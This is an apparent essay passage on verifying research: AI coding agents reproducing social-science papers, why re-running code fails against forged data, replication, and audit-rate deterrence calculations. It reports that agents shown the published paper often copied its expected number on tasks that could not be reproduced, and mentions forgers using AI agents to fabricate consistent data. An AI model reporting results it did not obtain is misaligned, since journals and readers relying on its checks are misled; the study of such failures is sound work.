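Other fields can rarely prove their results, but many results come from a calculation that someone else can repeat. In computational reproduction, a checker runs a paper's code on its data and compares the output with the reported results. This used to take a lot of work. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a project in economics and political science that needed 347 social scientists to reproduce 110 papers.

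AI agents can now do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks, such as finding a particular number, using the code and data from 54 papers without their titles and authors' names. In ten tasks, data or code were missing, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. The team then repeated the test with the published paper included, and again with a prompt that encouraged the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's.

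| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper and the leading prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Many of Codex's failures came from missing software it could not install, or from code that pointed to folders that existed only on the author's computer, rather than from the statistics. Claude Code got past all of these problems. The errors on the impossible tasks are more worrying, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. There were only ten of these tasks, each attempted three times, so the percentages are rough. Still, a journal would be wise to give the agent only the code and data, and compare its output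 with the paper afterwards.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested only papers they already knew to be reproducible, because they had run the code by hand and dropped papers whose code did not work. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the literature would pass, but they do give an idea of how many false alarms to expect. If a journal ran Claude Code on 1,000 sound papers and it did as well as in this test, about 220 would show at least one mismatch caused by the agent.

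Agents do worse when authors share their data but not their code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to write the analysis from the published description. A little over 40% of the regression coefficients and standard errors that the strongest models produced exactly matched the published ones. A mismatch is weak evidence against the authors, because their description may omit a choice that affects the result.

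The computing is probably cheap for most papers, since Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models for less than $2. Jessica thinks testing reproducibility is now trivial wherever the data can be public, and expects authors to run the same checks before they submit. It still takes people's time to work out whether the agent or the authors caused each mismatch. A bigger obstacle is that many authors never supply their data.

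Re-running an analysis offers almost no protection against invented data. Suppose a forger generates records for 200 patients in which a drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 8 points. An agent that re-runs the code on those records will also get 8. The forged study may pass more easily than an honest one, because an AI agent can write the spreadsheet and a tidy script together in minutes, while an honest team's code may have grown over several years on several computers. Re-running can still expose mistyped numbers, tables with no data behind them, and analyses that differ from the description in the paper.

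Re-running is a much stronger check when the computation is the experiment. If a paper reports that a new training method reaches 91% accuracy on a public test set, anyone with enough computing power can train the model again and measure its accuracy. To repeat a run exactly, they also need its seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 automated research systems released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces.

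### Measuring again

Physical replication means repeating an experiment with new samples, patients or participants. A forger with a good AI agent can make all of a study's records consistent with one another, but can't control what another laboratory measures. When no outsider holds records of the study, only new measurements are independent of the forgery.

Replication alone can't show whether a result was fabricated. A fabricated result can replicate if the forger guessed correctly, for example by inventing a trial of a drug that works. A failed replication doesn't prove fraud either, because even a well-designed replication typically has about a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect, and an honest false positive will usually fail to replicate. Someone still has to ask the original authors for their records before accusing them of misconduct.

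The main limit on replication is the time and money it takes. A well-known project to replicate 100 psychology studies took more than five years, according to *REPRO-Bench*. Jessica expects that AI agents able to recruit participants online could let one graduate student finish such a project in a summer. That may be right for questionnaires, but no agent can shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. Automated laboratories might make some chemistry cheaper to replicate, but they need checking too. Ding and colleagues note that one such laboratory was reported to have made dozens of new compounds, and that others later questioned how the compounds had been identified.

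### How many papers to audit

Since nobody can afford to replicate every experiment, a funder could replicate a random sample, so that no author knows in advance which papers it will choose. The sample has to be large enough to make fraud a bad bet. Suppose a fraudster gains G from a fake paper that goes undetected and loses L if caught. If the funder audits a share p of papers and always detects fakes, the fraudster's expected profit is:

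(1 − p)G − pL

Faking a paper loses money on average when the chance of being caught, p, is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an undetected fake and L is the loss if caught. If a fake paper brings a $5,000 bonus and getting caught costs $45,000 in lost salary and grants, the threshold is 10%. Assuming audits catch every fake they examine, a fraudster still makes $2,500 on average when 5% of papers are audited, but loses $1,000 on average when 12% are.

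In practice, audits miss some fakes. If an audit detects a fake with probability d, the threshold rises to G/(d(G + L)).

| Loss if caught | Audit always detects fakes | Audit detects half | Audit detects 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% | No rate is enough |
| 3 times the gain | 25% | 50% | No rate is enough |

The last column roughly describes a journal that only re-runs code. Even if such a journal audited every paper, a competent forger would still gain from forging.

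The loss from being caught is often small as well. Publishers rarely acted on the invented references found in the *Lancet* audit, and investigators must prove more than an honest mistake. If only one exposure in three led to a penalty, a loss of nine times the gain would fall to three times on average, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. A paper mill may lose little more than its fee, because its customers' names are on the papers. If the loss only equals the gain, the funder has to audit half of all papers.

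The calculation also treats the risk from each paper separately, so it underestimates how well audits deter prolific fraudsters. With a 10% audit rate, someone with 20 fake papers has an 88% chance of at least one being audited. If one confirmed fake leads to an investigation of all the author's work, the author has more to lose with every paper. This works less well against a mill that spreads its papers over hundreds of names.

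Replication audits can also punish honest authors. If one replication in five fails by chance and the funder treats every failure as fraud, a 10% audit rate would punish 2% of honest authors whose findings are true. A funder that investigates each failure first would avoid most of these wrongful punishments, but would clear some forgers whose invented records look convincing.

Finally, a publisher with 10,000 experimental papers a year would have to run 1,000 replications annually to cover 10% of them, ten times as many as the psychology project completed in more than five years. Replicating 1% would be more realistic, but it would deter fraud only if the loss from being caught were more than 99 times the gain from fraud. A publisher could instead use a cheaper audit for the larger sample, such as asking a hospital to confirm ten randomly chosen patients, and save replication for results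 that doctors are about to act on.
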